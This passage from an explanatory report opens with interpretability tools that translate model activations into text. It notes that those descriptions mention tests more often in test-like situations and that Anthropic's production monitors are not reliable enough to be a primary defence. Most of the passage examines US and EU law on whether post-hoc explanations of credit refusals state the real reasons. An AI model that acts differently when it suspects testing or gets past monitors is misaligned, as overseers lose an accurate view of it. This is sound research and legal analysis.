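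Other descriptions needed separate evidence before anyone could rely on them. When early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers searched the training data and found translated questions paired with untranslated answers, which would explain the behavior. No such evidence exists for whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could show only that the descriptions mentioned tests more often when the situation looked like a test. The descriptions flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, and both were conversations about designing tests.

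The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that reads out individual concepts instead of writing sentences. It uses average gradients to estimate which concepts a model represents at an intermediate layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave poor readings. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate results a model had used, but they caution that the work is preliminary.

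Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text has turned out to be tractable, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood". A lender that rents a language model over the internet cannot use tools that translate activations unless the supplier gives it access to the activations.

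### Rationale or justification

The standards documents apply awkwardly to language models' explanations of themselves, because the documents' vocabulary suits a system that picks one decision from a short list. A language model that approves or refuses loans fits that description, but one that drafts medical advice does not. Behavioural accuracy compares decisions, so it has no obvious meaning for a page of prose.

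Written reasoning can also fall into two of TS 6254's categories at once. It is output because the system returns it, and it is also a step in the decision process if the answer depends on it. An assessor can test for this dependence by altering a sentence of the reasoning. If the decision changes, the sentence expresses something the system based its decision on, so it is a rationale, even if it is mistaken. For example, if a model wrongly writes "she has missed four payments" and refuses an application for that reason, the sentence accurately explains a bad decision and gives the applicant something to contest.

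Reasoning that actually used the applicant's debts but left out her postcode would also count as a rationale under TS 6254, which does not require completeness. NIST's accuracy principle gives better grounds for objecting to the omission, at least if an explanation that "correctly reflects the reason" cannot leave out the factor that decided the case.

An explanation that a language model writes after its decision has a weaker claim to faithfulness than one written before it. Until somebody tests it, the later explanation is at best a justification, even though the heading of clause 9.5.7 calls such text a rationale. It may not even be a post hoc explanation in TS 6254's sense, because a model may continue a letter without analysing anything. Writing in English does not make a model inherently interpretable either, because readers can understand the sentences but not the process that produced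 them.

The test is no harder than for other models if the assessor allows for chance. A language model may give different answers to the same application, so one rerun proves little. She could submit the application 20 times as it stands and 20 times with a higher income. If refusals fall from 19 to 2, income mattered, regardless of where the letter mentioned it. If they stay at 19, the explanation is wrong about the effect of income alone, and she should test the postcode next, even if the model's reasoning never mentions it.

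## What laws that require reasons ask of an explanation

A refused applicant may also have a legal right to be told why. TS 6254 presents its methods as a possible way to meet such requirements, but under US credit law and EU data protection law, it is not enough to give a reason that the system never used.

### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give a refused applicant specific reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator in charge of it, publishes an official commentary. According to that commentary's *Comment for 1002.9*, reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may cite only factors it scored and may not leave out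 any that was a principal reason. The lender must disclose such a factor, for example the age of a car, even when the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

The postcode lender's 400 letters break this rule because they cite income, which its model never considered. A letter that cites a surrogate's top feature complies only if the real model used that feature and the letter omits no principal reason. A letter that names only a trivial factor can express a rationale under TS 6254, but it breaks Regulation B because it omits the main reason.

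The commentary also covers lenders that score an application first and then have a person review it. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but the reviewer refuses her, the reasons must come from the review, even if the scoring system considered the same factors. The commentary also requires a lender to disclose any single negative factor, such as a bankruptcy, that triggers an automatic refusal. By the same logic, if a program refuses an applicant for missed payments without reading her income, the lender's letter cannot give her income as a reason.

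Beyond that, the commentary requires little detail about the computation. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A letter that lists missed payments and debt would be accurate whether the lender used the counter or the tie-breaker. An applicant whose letter lists only "income" gets a true reason but doesn't learn what income would have been enough.

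Lenders also have some freedom in choosing which reasons to list. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods. Both identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, but one uses the average for applicants at or just above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The applicant in the refused-loan case has an income of $20,000, one missed payment and $10,000 in debt. Suppose that applicants just above the passing score average $32,000 in income, no missed payments and $10,000 in debt, and that all applicants average $60,000 in income, 0.5 missed payments and the same debt.

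| Factor | Points below applicants just over the line | Points below all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| income | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| missed payments | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| debt | 0 | 0 |

One method ranks missed payments first, and the other ranks income first. Both lists are true, since the formula used both factors, but a lender with room for one reason could choose the method that gave the reason it preferred. It could lawfully stop at one reason only if the other was not also "principal". The commentary sets no threshold for "principal" and says only that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

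A neural network has no separate score for each factor, so a lender that uses a neural network needs a tool such as SHAP to produce those scores. If the tool uses conditional sampling, it may credit a factor that the model never scored, such as income at the postcode lender. A letter that cited that factor would be unlawful.

### The CFPB's circulars on complex algorithms

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB published two circulars applying these rules to AI. Circulars state policy and do not bind lenders by themselves. In the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot accurately identify its reasons for a refusal, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB described post-hoc methods as approximations whose accuracy lenders "must still be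 able to validate", and warned that validation might be impossible with less interpretable models.

The second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), concerned the checklist of common reasons on the official sample forms. A lender does not comply if it ticks the closest reason on the list when the real one is missing. In one of the CFPB's examples, which is almost the same as the postcode case, an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession. Giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because it affects future earnings. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would probably also have to give a more specific reason than "purchasing history".

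Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both, along with 65 other guidance documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), published on 12 May. It said it would issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but said it would not prioritise enforcement against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. The National Consumer Law Center still listed the 2022 circular as withdrawn in May 2026, and by July the CFPB had replaced the text of the 2023 circular on its website with a note that it was archived.

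NCLC (2025), the same law center, points out that the withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B or the official commentary, and that a court may still find the reasoning in a withdrawn circular persuasive. The CFPB said that some of its past guidance went beyond the law, but it did not cite either circular as an example. Much of the 2023 circular repeated text that is still in force. For instance, the rule against ticking the closest factor comes from an appendix to Regulation B, and CustomsMobile, a site that reposts federal regulations, still carried it in August 2026.

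The CFPB no longer tells lenders, as it once did in a footnote on post-hoc tools, that they must be able to validate the tool that produced a reason. A lender that sends a false reason still breaks the rule. Enforcement will probably be weaker too, although state attorneys general and other federal agencies can act.

The CFPB has since revised Regulation B, and the new version took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The duty to give reasons is not among the three major changes, but one change affects what an applicant can do with a true reason. The regulation now states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a policy that harms a protected group without intent to discriminate. A letter that truthfully cited a postcode could still alert an applicant that the lender was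 using a proxy for ethnic origin, but she would find it harder to bring a claim based on the effect alone. Husch Blackwell notes that courts, not the CFPB, ultimately decide what the Act means.

Some states are adding their own duties. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes. The data may run to hundreds of items with no indication of which ones mattered, so listing them does not give the reasons for the denial. An accurate list could still expose the postcode lender's income letters as false, because it would contain a postcode and no income.

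### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Legal scholars argued for years about what that phrase required. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information did not match the facts, since the actual profiling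 had led to the refusal.

That court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought Dun & Bradstreet should have to provide a list of other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

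In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be true, and concise and intelligible enough for her to understand which of her data the system had used. A complex formula or a description of every step would not meet this standard, because most people could not follow it. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. If the score Dun & Bradstreet had reported differed from the one behind the refusal, the company also had to explain the difference.

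The words "actually applied" rule out a justification that played no part in the decision. The postcode lender could not answer a request under the GDPR by citing income, however well its surrogate matched past decisions. But the judgment does not clearly require an explanation to be faithful to the computation. The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, telling her how much a change in the data taken into account would have changed the result could be enough. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which describes only the function. The national court has to decide whether it is enough in a particular case.

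The Court gave less guidance on how anyone could check that an explanation was true. The Austrian court had asked whether CK must be given enough information to determine that the decision was really based on it. The Court instead discussed her right to check that her personal data were correct. She could confirm that Dun & Bradstreet had her correct date of birth and still not know whether it had affected her score.

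Regulators and courts are better able than the applicant to check an explanation. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that this general exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy has to give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An authority that receives the scoring method can compare it with the explanation, even if the applicant never sees the method.

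The GDPR right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws heavily on it. If a loan officer gives the score only moderate weight, the right may still not apply.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

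The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk. *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, from the leasing trade association Leaseurope, confirms that these systems include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness.

Article 13 concerns what the provider, the company that develops a system, owes the deployer, such as a bank that uses it. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider's instructions must describe the system's ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not plainly oblige a provider to build in an explanation tool. The instructions must also be correct. A provider would breach Article 13 if it wrote in them that its model relied on income when the model relied on postcodes. The article does not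 set a test for the explanations that the software generates afterwards for individual applicants.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that people make based on a system's output, including some that the GDPR does not cover. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

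The main elements of a decision are presumably the factors that were used to make it, so an applicant's income would not qualify if nobody considered it. A harder case is a loan officer who refuses an application because a network gave it a poor score. The bank could say that the score was the main element and that the network's role was to supply it. Both statements would be true, but the applicant would not learn why her score was poor. A court might require more if it read "meaningful" as in Dun & Bradstreet, but the text of Article 86 refers to the deployer's decision and does not mention the logic inside the system.

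Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, until an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus changed the timetable. Article 13 now follows the new dates, which VdA, a Portuguese law firm, gives as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

The date for Article 86 is less clear. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by a German law firm, explains that the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 still stands and that the Omnibus postpones only some obligations and categories of system. The European Commission had proposed to delay the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 13, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. On that reading, an applicant could already invoke Article 86. A bank could reply that the right applies only to high-risk systems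 and that the rules for classifying systems as such are in the postponed sections, but a cautious bank would answer requests now.

### What a harmonised standard would add

A provider can choose how to show that it meets Article 13, but following a harmonised standard makes this easier. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write such a standard in support of a particular law. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, Article 40 of the AI Act gives any high-risk system that conforms to it a presumption of conformity. A regulator must then assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but can still prove otherwise.

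The presumption covers only the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, such as Article 13, and not Article 86 or the GDPR. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system that conforms fully to a harmonised standard and still break the law by sending an applicant a false reason.

The most relevant project is prEN 18229-1, a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight from the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. Its subject matches Article 13, so a European test of explanations would most naturally appear there. The work ran late, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, another law firm's summary, lists the absence of key harmonised standards among the reasons for the Omnibus. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules start once the standards were available, with December 2027 as the latest date for systems such as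 credit scoring. Lawmakers adopted fixed dates instead, so providers of these systems will have to comply by then whether or not a standard exists. Even a nearly finished draft gives no presumption of conformity until the *Official Journal* carries a reference to the standard.

Following ISO/IEC TS 6254 does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with EU law, because ISO and IEC wrote it as an international specification, not as a European standard requested by the Commission. A company could cite it as evidence that it chose its method carefully, and a court might give that some weight, but the court would still have to decide whether the reasons the company gave were the real ones. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act similarly protects lenders that rely in good faith on the CFPB's official interpretations, but not those that rely on ISO documents. A lender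 that chose a method from TS 6254 could not use the specification as a defence if its letters gave applicants justifications instead of the real reasons.

### Whether post-hoc explanations can meet these duties

Legal scholars first disagreed about whether the GDPR required explanations of individual decisions. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the regulation gave people only a right to general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that the information had to be good enough for people to exercise their other rights, such as contesting a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union came much closer to Selbst and Powles's view when it recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the decision-making mechanism and its result.

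In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), the computer scientist Sebastian Bordt, the legal scholar Michèle Finck and two colleagues argued that post-hoc explanations cannot serve the purpose of laws that require reasons. A lender and a refused applicant have opposing interests. Post-hoc methods give different explanations under different settings, and for an opaque model there is usually no agreed way to say which one is right. The lender can therefore pick the explanation that suits it without the applicant being able to tell.

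Wachter and her co-authors are more optimistic about counterfactuals, which they proposed partly to serve the aims of the GDPR without explaining a model's internal workings. The Court's remark about changes in the data gives their view some support, but it does not answer the objection of Barocas and colleagues that the lender chooses which true statements the applicant receives.

Bordt and colleagues are right about the lender's incentives, but their conclusion is too broad for credit decisions. The two methods in the CFPB's commentary can rank different reasons first even for a formula that anyone can read, so lenders can face a choice between several true explanations even without post-hoc tools, and American law tolerates this. It does not tolerate false reasons, but anyone who can query the model can check for them, for example by testing whether income affected a refusal, whichever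 tool produced the letter. A post-hoc explanation can therefore meet the American and European duties if the lender has checked it against the model, as the CFPB's footnote required, while an unchecked surrogate would meet them only by chance.

The argument is much stronger when nobody outside the company can query the model. CK had grounds for suspicion because the phone company had refused her a contract for 10 euros a month, even though Dun & Bradstreet's information suggested that her credit was very good. If Dun & Bradstreet had instead cited a low income, that would have been consistent with the refusal, and she would have had much less reason to go to court.
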